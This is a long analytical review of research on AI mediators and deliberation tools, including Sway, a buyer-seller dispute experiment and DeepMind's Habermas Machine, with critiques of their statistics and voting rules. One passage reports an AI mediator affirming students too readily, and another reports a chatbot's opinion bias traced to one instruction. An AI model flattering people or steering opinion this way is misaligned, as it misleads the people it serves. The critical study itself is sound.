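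Sway flagged fewer than 0.4 per cent of more than 250,000 messages as unconstructive, or roughly 1,000. If all 250,000 came from the 11,000 students, at least nine in ten students never saw a suggested rewording. Sway's results therefore provide very little evidence about rewording, and they come almost entirely from conversations that were already civil.

The students had good reasons to be civil. They were usually doing coursework with a classmate, and instructors could see whether they had taken part. As far as anyone knows, they had not quarreled with their partner about the topic before. They also had little at stake in the outcome. Anna and Ben have to live with the result of their argument, nobody has assigned them to keep talking, and by the fourth message they have already insulted each other.

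Teachers' reports come from the same calm setting. In Dan Stone's class at Bowdoin College, according to Jones, 60 per cent of students rated Sway "good" or "awesome", 91 per cent felt comfortable giving their real views and nobody felt offended. In a second course, 90 per cent gave their chat one of the top two ratings. Stone could see the quiz scores, but the article doesn't report them. *Now I Want to Listen More*, presented at a conference in August 2026, describes using Sway in two large lecture classes and a seminar on gender. It credits Sway and other activities with making students more curious and more aware of the limits of their knowledge, so Sway's own contribution is unclear. In November 2026, The College Fix's *Debate tool brings controversy into the classroom* reported that professors found discussions of topics such as immigration and abortion more productive with Sway.

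The thousand or so flagged messages are most like the neighbours' quarrel. For a random half of the messages Sway flags, excluding threats and slurs, the developers could have it suggest a rewording, and for the other half they could have Guide step in. They could then compare how the partner replied, whether the pair kept talking, and how well each student did on the quiz.

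## An AI mediator in a heated dispute between buyer and seller

Sway's chats were mostly calm, whereas Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, studied a dispute in which both sides feel wronged from the start. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the wrong one arrived. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing and refuses a refund. By the time they talk, each has posted a bad review of the other.

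In the experiment, 164 people in the United States played the seller in a text chat, and the language model GPT-4o played the buyer. An AI mediated for 55 of the sellers, a person with no training in mediation did so for 50, and the other 59 had no mediator. The two sides had to settle the refund, the two reviews and any apologies. Sellers were paid $3.50 and could earn a bonus of up to $3 for a deal that met their priorities, but they got no bonus if either side walked away.

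After each message from the buyer or seller, the mediator could step in or stay silent. In the AI version, GPT-5 mini read the chat and rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10. If the rating was above 7, the larger, slower GPT-5 wrote a message. Using GPT-5 only in those cases kept the chat moving. The human mediators worked from nearly the same instructions, which listed five reasons to step in: escalation, deadlock, misunderstanding, unreasonable demands and a request for help.

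### Calmer messages, but no clear rise in deals

| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Mediator's messages per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | – |
| Seller's negative emotion, before and after a mediator's message | 0.24, then 0.18 | No significant fall | No significant fall |
| Disputes that ended in a walk-away | 47% | 58% | 54% |

Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the emotion in each message by dividing a total of 1 among six emotions and "neutral". For example, "NO REFUND ALL SALES ARE FINAL PERIOD" scored 0.9 for anger and 0.1 for neutral. The negative emotion score is the sum of the scores for anger, fear and sadness.

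Milder messages often follow heated ones even when nobody intervenes, so a fall in negative emotion after the mediator steps in could be regression to the mean. To test this, Hale and Gratch had GPT-5 mini mark the points in the unmediated chats where it would have stepped in. The sellers' negative emotion did not fall significantly at those points, which suggests that the AI's messages contributed to the fall in the mediated chats.

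It is less clear what the difference was. The scores measure the sellers' words rather than their feelings, and a seller who has just received a concrete offer will probably write about the offer. A reply such as "I could do a partial refund" contains little anger, even if the seller is angry. The scoring is also questionable. When people rated 50 of the sellers' messages, their average ratings correlated moderately with the model's for anger (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). Yet fear contributed about as much to the result as anger did, so part of the measured fall may be in an emotion that human readers don't see in the messages.

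The walk-away rate was lower with the AI mediator, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance more than half the time if mediation had no effect. The experiment was too small to show whether mediation helps. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between 47 and 58 per cent, researchers would need roughly 340 disputes in each group.

The use of an AI buyer is another reason for caution. When two people play out the same scenario without a mediator, about one dispute in five ends with someone walking away. In this study more than half did, so GPT-4o was probably a more stubborn opponent than most people. The mediator also had only one person to calm down. In a real dispute, it would have to keep the trust of two angry people, each of whom might see kindness toward the other as bias.

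### How a trade can leave both sides better off

Before the chat, each seller divided 100 points among the issues by how much each mattered to them. The buyer always gave 57 points to the refund, 16 to getting the seller's review removed, 14 to keeping its own review and 13 to an apology. A seller who cares most about reputation might give 50 points to getting the buyer's review removed, 20 to keeping the money, and 15 each to keeping their own review and receiving an apology. Two possible deals, both without apologies, would score as follows.

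| Deal | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the money back, both reviews stay | 42.5 | 25 | 67.5 |
| All the money back, both reviews removed | 73 | 50 | 123 |

The first deal splits the difference on the money. The second is better for both sides because each gives up something it values less than the other side does. Hale and Gratch measured the room for such trades by comparing the two lists of points, b for the buyer and s for the seller:

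room for trade = 1 − (b · s) ÷ (‖b‖ ‖s‖)

The result is 0 if both sides have identical priorities and 1 if no issue matters to both. It is 0.37 for the imagined seller.

The AI's advantage over human mediators in total points seemed to grow with the room for trade, but this trend narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .056, against .05). Because the result is only about how the advantage changed with the room for trade, it doesn't show that the AI produced better outcomes in general. A walk-away counted as zero points, so a higher total could reflect more deals as well as better ones.

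The AI may have helped by proposing trade-offs. Mediators could speak after each message, and the AI proposed a trade-off at 38 per cent of these opportunities, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. One AI message offered two possible deals. In the first, the buyer "posts a brief apology; Seller removes/updates the review the same day", and the seller adds a store credit. One human mediator said that "both the buyer and seller will have to make some compromises", but didn't suggest any.

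The human and AI mediators could both see how each side had divided its points, so the humans had the information they needed to propose a specific trade. Mediators rarely start with this information. In the neighbours' thread, a mediator would have to ask Ben how much the clinic matters to him before it could suggest anything sensible.

### Helping people talk or proposing a solution

In *facilitative* mediation, the mediator helps people talk, by asking questions and restating what each side means, and leaves the solution to them. In *evaluative* mediation, the mediator also suggests solutions. Sway's Guide is mostly facilitative. Hale and Gratch place their AI closer to the evaluative kind, although they had told it to be neutral and to guide the parties towards a voluntary agreement. (The Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements for divided groups, goes further and writes the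 joint text itself.)

Proposing solutions works well in a refund dispute because the buyer and seller can divide the money and trade concessions. They don't have to agree on who misread the listing, and they may never deal with each other again. Dyspute.ai, a company profiled in Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion*, built its AI mediator for disputes such as missing refunds and withheld deposits, where a human mediator would cost too much.

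People who disagree about values have less to trade than a buyer and seller do. Someone who opposes abortion won't soften that view in return for a concession on gun control, and a mediator who proposes the swap will probably offend both sides. Each person can come to understand better why the other holds their view, and for this they need questions and restatements more than offers.

Even the jersey dispute was about more than money. In one exchange that Hale and Gratch print, a human mediator suggested a refund in return for the jersey, and both sides accepted the idea. But the seller also wanted an apology, and the buyer refused to give one unless the seller admitted a mistake. The chat ended without a deal because they could not agree on who was to blame.

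Anna and Ben's quarrel also has two parts. An exception for his mother's trips to the clinic might solve the practical part, but it would not undo Anna's accusation about parking.

Simulations give some support to this distinction. Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, had language models play the parties in 40 disputes modelled on real ones, all of which the simulated parties had failed to settle by themselves in three attempts. The researchers then added one of eight AI mediators and measured how much of the remaining disagreement it removed:

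gain = (agreement with mediator − agreement without) ÷ (1 − agreement without)

Agreement runs from 0 to 1, so a mediator that raises it from 0.4 to 0.6 has a gain of one third. The best mediator's average gain was 34 per cent. Across all eight mediators, the average gain was 41 per cent in commercial transactions, 22 per cent in public policy and 17 per cent in disputes within organisations. These disputes differ in more than the role of values, so the comparison is only suggestive. Most of the mediators were small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones might do better. The mediators also had to infer the parties' priorities from the conversation, whereas those in the jersey experiment could see them.

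People may also react differently to the two roles when they know an AI fills them. Hale and Gratch told the sellers only after the chat which of the others had been AI, so some may have taken the AI mediator for a person. In *Mediating under the Shadow of AI*, Park (2025) tested reactions to an openly artificial mediator in an online experiment on court-connected mediation with 1,000 people. One version used a chatbot as mediator, and another used AI to write the settlement proposal. People were sceptical at first, but much less so after they had gone through the process and read the proposal.

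### When to step in

Hale and Gratch based their threshold of 7 on earlier work with recorded disputes. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 read 1,782 recorded jersey disputes and rate the need for a mediator after each exchange. Its ratings averaged 5.5 in disputes that ended with someone walking away and 3.2 in those that ended in a deal. They were also higher when the buyer and seller had reported more frustration. A model can therefore recognise a dispute that is going badly, but it is harder to know whether a message would help at that moment.

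Yun and colleagues tested eight mediators, and the two that responded fastest when agreement dropped had the smallest gains because they interrupted often and to little effect. When both parties were quick to anger, every mediator did worse, and interventions helped most near the start, before positions had hardened. In disputes with a long history or a third party, later interventions such as summaries were more useful.

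The right amount of intervention also depends on how people handle conflict. In the *ProMediate* simulations (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025), agreement between competitive parties rose over the conversation by 6.8 percentage points without a mediator and by 10.7 points with an active one. When the parties preferred to avoid contentious topics, agreement rose by 17.5 points without a mediator and by only 13.3 points with the same active one. These parties were making progress on the easier issues by themselves, and the interruptions may have slowed them down.

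Models can also misjudge when to step in. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CC-MEDIATION*, gave six older models artificial ten-turn dialogues between people from different cultures and had them pick the turn at which a mediator should intervene. The models chose the intended turn between 11 and 36 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing. Five of the six usually chose a turn before the conflict had begun. After training on about 1,500 similar dialogues, three of the models got at least 92 per cent right, though they may have learned how these dialogues introduce a conflict rather than how real conflicts begin.

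The best time to intervene between Anna and Ben would be right after Ben's first reply, when one question could clear up what he meant by "fine". But that reply contains no insult or threat, so a monitor that looks mainly for escalation would probably not intervene until Anna accused him of caring about his parking space. To prevent misunderstandings, a monitor would have to look for ambiguous messages, even when nobody sounds angry. It would also have to ignore most of them, since almost any short message is ambiguous and few lead to a quarrel.

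### Tests without live disputants

Many tests of AI mediators use recorded or invented quarrels, which are cheaper and raise fewer ethical problems than making people angry. For *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan, Westermann and colleagues wrote 50 disputes of four messages each and compared GPT-4o's interventions with their own. Raters who did not know which was which rated the model's choice of approach at least as good in 62 per cent of cases, and its wording at least as good in 84 per cent.

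Raters often marked the human messages down for proposing very specific solutions or saying who was at fault. But Hale and Gratch treat specific proposals as a possible strength of their AI, so a mediator could do well in one study and badly in the other for the same behaviour. Fluency may also have influenced the ratings. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have had an advantage because none of their writers or raters had training in mediation or spoke English as a first language.

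Hale and colleagues found a similar result with the recorded jersey disputes. Of 106 people who compared an intervention by GPT-4 with one by an untrained person, 71 thought the model's would be more effective. They also rated its messages as more likely to lead to a resolution. But when Hale and Gratch later put an AI mediator into live disputes, the walk-away rate did not fall significantly.

The test most similar to the neighbours' argument uses real hostile exchanges from Reddit. In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) collected 737 threads containing flame wars, which are long exchanges of personal attacks. Twelve models each assessed who was being unfair and what had caused the escalation, then wrote a message to calm things down. Another model graded the results and gave all twelve similar averages, between 7.8 and 8.4 out of 10.

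The original Reddit users never saw these messages. A small language model simulated their replies, which contained fewer toxic words and exclamation marks than the real ones but were hardly less argumentative. The study also compared the AI messages with some by human mediators, but only in style. The models' messages were longer and harder to read, while the humans asked more questions. A short question may help more with a misunderstanding like Anna's than a long, balanced summary.

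Offline scoring can show whether a message is polite, impartial and relevant to the dispute, but not how an angry person would react to it, because no angry person receives it. A simulated user may be easier or harder to calm than a real one. GPT-4o seems to have been harder to calm when it played the buyer.

High ratings may not even predict success within a simulation. Liu and colleagues had a model rate how well each intervention addressed the problems in the conversation, then checked how agreement changed over the next few turns. The correlation was 0.01, practically zero. They suggest that good mediation sometimes brings a hidden disagreement into the open, so agreement falls before it rises. That is plausible, but it means a test has to follow the conversation to its end.

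Hale and colleagues followed 98 live disputes between two people, with an untrained human as mediator. The pair reached a deal in 81 per cent of disputes in which the mediator spoke and 77 per cent of those in which the mediator stayed silent, a difference that could easily be chance. They then asked GPT-4o when it would have stepped in. Where the human's timing was closer to the model's, 11 per cent of disputes ended with someone walking away, compared with 29 per cent where it was further from the model's. Easy disputes could produce this pattern whether or not the model's judgement is good. When a conversation is going well, neither the human nor the model has much reason to interrupt, so their timing matches and the dispute ends in a deal anyway. Hale and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to test a model as mediator between two human disputants. The later experiment only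 partly met that need because its buyer was an AI.

### What the two sides learned about each other

Hale and Gratch did not measure whether the sellers understood the buyer any better. They could have used the guessing test that Eyal and colleagues used with couples, by asking each seller to guess how the buyer had divided its 100 points. With two human players, each could guess how the other had divided their points.

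In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) had 38 students prepare for a dispute with two fictional roommates about chores, guests and quiet hours. Each student talked privately for eight to ten minutes with either an AI or a professional mediator. The AI inferred the students' preferences more accurately than the professionals did, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95. But neither kind of mediator made students feel significantly more ready to take their roommates' perspective.

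The AI also agreed with the students too readily. About 37 per cent of its messages contained affirming remarks, compared with 19 per cent of the professionals'. Students rated how much the disputed issues mattered to them on a 5-point scale. Their ratings rose by an average of 0.20 after they talked to the AI and fell by 0.36 after they talked to a professional, which suggests that the professionals left them more flexible. Bergen and Kraus then told the AI to challenge vague answers and affirm less. In a new group of 22 students, affirming remarks fell to 17 per cent of its messages, but the students' trust in it no longer rose significantly. If a mediator privately assured both Anna and Ben that they were being reasonable, they might like it better and be less willing to compromise.

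## The Habermas Machine: AI-written statements of common ground

The mediators in Bergen and Kraus's experiment talked to each student in private, an arrangement professionals call a caucus. The Habermas Machine, a system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, works only this way. Each member of a group writes to it privately, and it drafts a statement that they might all endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) describes experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The researchers named the system after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher known for his work on how people reach agreement by reasoning together. The participants had no quarrel and never exchanged a message, so these experiments resemble Anna and Ben's thread even less than Sway's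 classroom chats do.

### From private opinions to a joint text

A group usually has five members and spends about 15 minutes on each question.

1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. A smaller model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, going only by what that member has written.
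4. The system counts these predictions as votes and keeps the winner. It repeats the drafting and voting until it has several winners to show the members.
5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each member privately criticises the chosen statement. The system drafts and votes again with the critiques added, and the members finally choose between the initial and the revised statement.

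Being asked to write a paragraph might help Ben more than anything the models do with it. If he has five minutes to explain his view on closing the street, he will probably write more than "Fine" and mention his mother.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) say in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election, which uses the predictions from step 3, contributed more than any other part of the system to statements that people endorsed. The small model that makes these predictions did better than a much larger general-purpose model because the researchers had trained it on earlier participants' rankings.

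Its mistakes may affect some people more than others, however. Language models can be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, and someone who explains himself badly may be assigned a vote he would not have cast. If Ben's paragraph is as terse as his messages, the model might count him as an opponent of the closure. Tessler and Evans's team suggest showing people their predicted rankings so they can correct them, or having the system ask a question when it is unsure.

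### How the election works

The system uses the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. Suppose it has three candidate statements about the street. *Closure* would ban cars at all times. *Compromise* would ban them in the afternoons, with an exception for residents who cannot walk far. *Open* would leave the street as it is. Five neighbours rank them as follows.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
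|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and a friend | Closure | Compromise | Open |
| Ben | Compromise | Open | Closure |
| Two opponents | Open | Compromise | Closure |

Compromise beats Closure by three votes to two, because Ben and the opponents prefer it. It also beats Open by three to two, because Ben, Anna and her friend prefer it. So it wins, although only Ben put it first. If the system had counted only first choices, Closure and Open would have tied with two votes each.

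The opponents could upset this result by pretending to like Compromise least. Closure would then beat Compromise by four to one, Compromise would still beat Open by three to two, and Open would beat Closure by three to two. When results form a cycle like this, the Schulze method compares chains of wins, judging each chain by its narrowest win. Here Closure and Open tie for first, and Compromise is eliminated. The opponents would therefore give up a certain compromise for a gamble between the outcome they want most and the one they want least. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the machine assumes people are sincere, and calls for research into how they might manipulate it.

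Honest voting can also go badly for a minority. Suppose Ben moves away and his replacement ranks the statements as Anna does. Closure now beats both alternatives by three to two and wins, although two of the five neighbours like it least and nobody puts Compromise last. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object to the Schulze method for this reason. They propose a rule that lets a minority veto what it dislikes most, in proportion to its size. A set of voters can block a statement if

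share of candidates they all prefer to it > 1 − their share of the voters

The two opponents make up 40 per cent of the voters, so they can block Closure if they prefer more than 60 per cent of the candidates to it. They prefer two of the three, or 67 per cent, so they can block it. Anna's side makes up 60 per cent of the voters, so it can block a statement if it prefers more than 40 per cent of the candidates to that statement. It prefers two of the three to Open, which it can therefore block, but only one of the three to Compromise. Compromise is the only statement left.

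The rules differ most when there are only two voters. If only Anna and Ben vote, with the rankings in the table, both prefer Compromise to Open. But Anna prefers Closure to Compromise and Ben prefers the reverse, so that comparison is a tie, as is the one between Closure and Open. When two voters disagree about a comparison, it ends in a tie, so a statement can win outright only if both prefer it to every other. Here Closure and Compromise tie for first place, and the system would need another way to choose between Anna's favourite and Ben's.

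The veto rule does better. Anna and Ben are each half of the electorate, so each can block any statement that they rank below more than half of the candidates. Ben blocks Closure and Anna blocks Open, which leaves Compromise. But Chooi and colleagues designed the rule for large populations and tested it on ChatGPT-generated preferences, so nobody knows how two angry neighbours would respond to it.

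### Slightly better drafts than people wrote

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators received instruction in writing group statements and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred theirs, but they were not professionals. The other members compared the mediator's statement with one from the machine and preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time.

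That is a modest lead over amateurs. Part of it may come from length, since the machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, and longer statements tended to get better ratings. People still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length. The comparison covered only first drafts, with no critiques, so it may understate what the full procedure can do. Tessler and colleagues consider the machine's speed more important than its lead, because it takes seconds to write a statement and a person takes several minutes.

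Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, rated both kinds of statement. They rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view and less like one person's opinion. Their ratings showed no reliable difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarizing. The machine was therefore not reliably better than an amateur on the two questions that would matter most to Ben, fairness and inclusion of the minority's view, although the article's summary lists "perceived fairness" among its advantages.

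The critiques helped. In three large samples, people chose the revised statement over the initial one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred the revised statement only because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques and then ranked statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. People ranked that version's statements higher.

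### How far opinions moved

Participants rated their position on each question before and after the session. Tessler and colleagues then calculated how one-sided each group was:

group agreement = |share who agree − share who disagree|

If three of five members agree and two disagree, group agreement is 60 − 40 = 20 points. If one of the two who disagree changes sides, it rises to 80 − 20 = 60. On average, group agreement rose by about 8 points, equivalent to one person in 25 changing sides, or one in every five groups. In one of the three samples, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. The measure does not reflect how strongly people feel, so a move from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree" leaves it unchanged.

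Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions instead of the machine's statements, and their agreement did not rise. So something about the joint statements, beyond showing what others thought, brought people closer.

The Habermas Machine study does not show that the machine does more than a conversation would. The article's summary says the comparison group "directly exchanged views", but its members could not ask a question or answer an objection. Li and colleagues had people reflect with a chatbot, reflect in writing, or watch an unrelated video before a group chat. They measured the gap between the two most extreme opinions in each group before and after the chat. The gap narrowed by 0.56 in the chatbot groups, 0.45 in the writing groups, and 0.37 in the video groups, so ordinary discussion can bring people closer without any AI. Human mediators may also be able to do the same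 as the machine. Tessler and colleagues found a similar convergence in the rounds where the group preferred the human's statement, and they suggest that the private procedure may be responsible rather than anything special about AI.

Participants' reports about themselves are harder to interpret. They said their view had not changed after 60 per cent of the discussions, and that it had moved closer to the group's after 30 per cent. Yet two-thirds of the time, they said the group's final statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. Some may have changed their minds without noticing, while others may have found that the machine put their view better than they had managed to in five minutes.

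### How much weight a minority gets

A joint statement can win broad support while ignoring the minority. To check for this, the researchers converted every opinion and statement into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They did the same for a plain "yes" and "no" to each question, drew a line between the two, and measured where each text fell along it. They estimated how much the minority's opinions contributed to the group statement's position on that line.

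Minorities made up 29 per cent of group members on average, and their opinions had a matching weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, which put the revised statements somewhat nearer the middle between the two sides. People's own opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent.

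These weights are averages, and as Chooi and colleagues point out, they guarantee nothing to the minority in any particular group. They are also a poor measure of how well a statement represents someone like Ben, whose opinion is "yes, if my mother can still get to the clinic". Both his opinion and the statement "There are good arguments on both sides" lie somewhere near the middle of the line, so the statement would count as giving his opinion plenty of weight even though it doesn't mention his condition.

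### Asylum, prisons and national pride

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. For a more representative test, Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, to recruit 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The group met online for three one-hour sessions in spring 2023. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one had no experts or fact-finding.

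All the groups discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether opinions moved in the same direction everywhere. They found some evidence of this on five questions.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
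| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum and marginal for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 per cent, but this rise could be due to chance.

On asylum, a minority position became a narrow majority in about a quarter of an hour. If a language model can do that by drafting a few paragraphs, it matters a lot whether the model leans to one side. To test for this, Tessler and colleagues calculated the share of the machine's statements in each discussion that fell on the "agree" side of the group's middle opinion. If the machine's lean were driving people's opinions, groups that saw a larger share of such statements should have moved further towards agreeing. The relationship was in that direction, but it was weak (0.11) and not statistically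 significant (p = .152). In the article's summary, the researchers conclude that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI".

That is more than the test can show. With a standard error of 0.07, the true relationship could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.03 to 0.25, so the result is as compatible with a relationship twice as strong as the estimate as it is with none. The test also compares discussions with each other. If every group saw statements that leaned equally far towards easier asylum, and every group moved by 12 points as a result, the test would find nothing because the groups would not differ.

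The yes-no line is also a crude measure. Positions on it accounted for only about 41 per cent of the variation in how people rated their own views. Two statements could lie at the same point even if one mentions families fleeing war and the other mentions pressure on housing. The test would therefore miss a slant in the choice of arguments, and other tests have found this kind of slant in chatbots.

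The pattern of the shifts is some evidence that the machine didn't simply push people to the left. A machine with a left-wing lean might have raised support for easier asylum and a higher minimum wage, but it probably wouldn't have raised support for national pride or left views on Brexit unchanged. However, the assembly had no comparison group that thought about the same nine questions for the same length of time without the machine. Writing a paragraph about asylum seekers may be enough to make people more sympathetic to them, even without the machine.

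A test that found no bias would also apply only to the version tested. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examines Grok's background notes on abortion and traces their pro-life bias to a single guideline in the model's instructions. Without that guideline, the bias was no longer statistically significant. Anyone who runs a system like the Habermas Machine would need to repeat the bias test after every change to the model or its instructions.

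### Endorsing a text without understanding a person

In the main experiments, group members saw only the machine's statements, not each other's opinions. The statements combine those opinions without attributing them to anyone, so a member could endorse a statement without knowing why someone else needed a particular sentence in it.

Tessler and colleagues report that, in surveys after the sessions, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints, usually felt they had influenced the outcome, and almost never felt pressured to adopt a view. These answers are a hint of better understanding, but they are only people's own impressions. The researchers already had everyone's ratings, so they could have tested understanding with one more question, asking participants to guess each other's ratings as in the test for couples.

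The 2026 paper acknowledges that people in a caucus, who never meet, have little chance to build trust, empathy or reciprocity, and that resolving a conflict may depend on these more than on an agreed document. A policy that everyone supports in principle can still fail in practice if the people carrying it out don't trust each other. Anna and Ben might both sign the compromise, then fall out again the first time a car with Ben's mother in it drives past the children.

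In return, people can be more candid with a machine that passes on their views without their names. In a group of five, this could help Ben, because the others would consider the clinic without first wondering about his motives. It would not help for long in a group of two, because Anna would immediately know that the condition was his.

### Whether agreement is the right aim

The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg replied to the original article in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that people may trust the machine because it seems objective, even though its results depend on its designers' choices, such as how to count the rankings and train the models. In the example of the five neighbours, after Ben leaves, the Schulze method picks Closure and the veto rule picks Compromise from the same votes, but someone told that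 "the algorithm found the common ground" would not suspect that there were two answers.

Participants knew that an algorithm had written the group statements, which could have made the statements seem more objective and easier to accept. Knowing this could also have put them off, as it did the people who received AI-written emotional support. Researchers could test for these effects by showing the same statement to different groups and telling half of the groups that a person wrote it.

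In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández argues more broadly that the machine treats agreement as the purpose of deliberation and people as suppliers of opinions and ratings. Participants never have to give each other reasons or hear objections, so when their views change, it is not because of another person's argument. He also thinks the designers misread Habermas, the philosopher they named the machine after. They credit him with the idea that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions, but Palomo Hernández says Habermas calls consensus "unattainable" and asks only that people enter a discussion open to reaching agreement. On this reading, whatever they decide remains open to challenge, and a discussion that ends in disagreement has not failed.

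Several others share this worry. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes a similar argument by Volpe and concludes that endorsement is too weak a measure, because people must also be able to trace and contest how a system has represented them. The machine's critique stage lets them contest a statement, but not trace which of its sentences came from whom. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics in the *Science* article but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) extends the criticism to technological fixes for democracy in general.

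Palomo Hernández objects that DeepMind controlled the agenda, because a model generated questions from 175 examples and the researchers removed the ones likely to provoke offensive comments. But he concedes that a group could use the machine on a question of its own, as the neighbours would. He also describes the machine's standard of fairness as utilitarian, meaning that it adds up everyone's satisfaction. That was true of a 2022 predecessor, but the Habermas Machine uses an election instead.

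His central point about agreement is stronger. The machine always returns a winner, and a statement can win just by being less unpopular than the others. The procedure has no way to report that the five members do not agree. Somebody would have to check the members' ratings to see that nobody liked a statement.

Tessler and Evans's team address this in the 2026 paper, though not in direct reply to Cohen and Kugelberg's letter, which appeared after they first presented the paper at a workshop in April 2025. They use "common ground" to mean what people are willing to accept for the purposes of a discussion, whether or not they believe it. A statement could take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" and serve as the agenda for the next discussion. People might also endorse a statement they partly disagree with because they consider the process fair. The output is a proposal that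 they are free to reject.

For the neighbours, a statement of that kind might be the most useful thing the machine could write: "We agree that children should be able to play outside. We disagree about whether to close the street all day. Some of us could support a closure only if people who cannot walk far can still be driven to their door." This would commit nobody to anything, and it would tell Anna what Ben had been trying to say. But in the experiments, the machine aimed for statements that people would endorse, and it is unclear how often it would choose this one over a blander one that everyone could agree with. The 2026 paper warns that this aim could produce short, empty statements in large groups.

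### Whether rankings can show shared reasoning

Flechtner, whose experiments found a narrow range of views in groups of models, accepts that the Habermas Machine writes statements that people rank highly. He objects that two different processes would produce the same rankings. People may have considered each other's reasons and reached common ground, or the model may have found wording vague or agreeable enough to satisfy everyone. The published results can't show which happened, so he calls them "underdetermined" rather than wrong.

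He proposes to separate them with the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as "Children need somewhere safe to play", and rank a few policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how similar their considerations are (c) and how similar their policy rankings are (p), both as correlations from −1 to 1. The index is high when the two match:

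index = 1 − 2 × average of |c − p| over all pairs

| Anna and Ben | c | p | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share few considerations but rank the policies alike | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Share most considerations and rank the policies alike | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Share few considerations and rank the policies differently | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

In the first row, they agree on a policy but not on what matters. Vague wording might produce this result, which shows up in the index but wouldn't in a vote. As the last row shows, the index also doesn't penalise people for disagreeing if their different conclusions reflect different considerations.

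That makes the index a better test of deliberation than endorsement is, and DeepMind could easily add it to a future experiment. But it doesn't measure accurate understanding. Anna and Ben could get the top score in the last row without ever having met. If their score rose after they used the machine, that would show that their views had become more consistent with each other, not that Anna could say why Ben wanted an exception.

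### Newer models and other designs

DeepMind built the machine on Chinchilla, a 2022 model. Tessler and colleagues found that it did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a newer model that was given only instructions. They expected a larger model with the same special training to do better still. Later trials seem to have tested related ideas rather than repeated the whole experiment.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) studies people talking directly to each other, which the Habermas Machine leaves out. Groups of three discussed how to divide money between charities, some with a language model facilitating the chat. Participants' average rating of how heard they felt was 4.5 without a model and 4.4 with either of two facilitation styles. Satisfaction was 4.5 in all three conditions. Participants already felt heard without a model, so a facilitator had little to improve, and the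 task was presumably much calmer than an argument about one's own street.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) compares 4,088 conversations with six models on 65 policy questions to deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of people read balanced information about an issue and then discuss it with each other. The polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average opinions, but there was no evidence that the conversations with models did. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the models were not mediating between people. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that other uses of a model would produce the convergence seen in the Habermas Machine experiments.

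In a larger neighbourhood, Ben's condition could also be lost as statements are combined. The 2026 paper names neighbourhood associations among the practical uses for such a system, and suggests that 1,000 residents could form 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine those statements ten at a time, and then combine the results. Residents could check each stage more easily than one enormous summary. But if Ben's table was the only one in its set of ten to mention access for people who cannot walk far, the second round of drafting might well leave it out, and the residents voting on the final text would never learn that anyone had raised it.

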